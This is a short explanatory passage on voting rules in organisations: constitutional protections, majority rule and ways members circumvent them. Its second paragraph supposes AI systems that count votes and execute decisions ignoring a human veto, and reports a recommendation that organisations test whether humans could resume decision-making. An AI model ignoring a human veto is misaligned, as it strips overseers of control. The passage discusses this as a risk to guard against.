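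A constitution can also make its voting rule harder to change than ordinary laws, or forbid rules that treat members differently. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson found that when the same rule governs both ordinary decisions and changes to the rule, simple majority is the only stable rule that treats everyone alike. But members can get around constitutional protections through ordinary votes. Gafni's example is paying interest on voting tokens, which steadily increases the votes of large holders without changing the voting rule.

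Every rule described here also depends on members obeying it. A human veto has little effect if AI systems count the votes, carry out the decisions and can ignore the veto. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping enough people with the skills and institutional knowledge to do the work. A hospital, for example, could run a department without its AI systems for a week and see which decisions its staff could still make.
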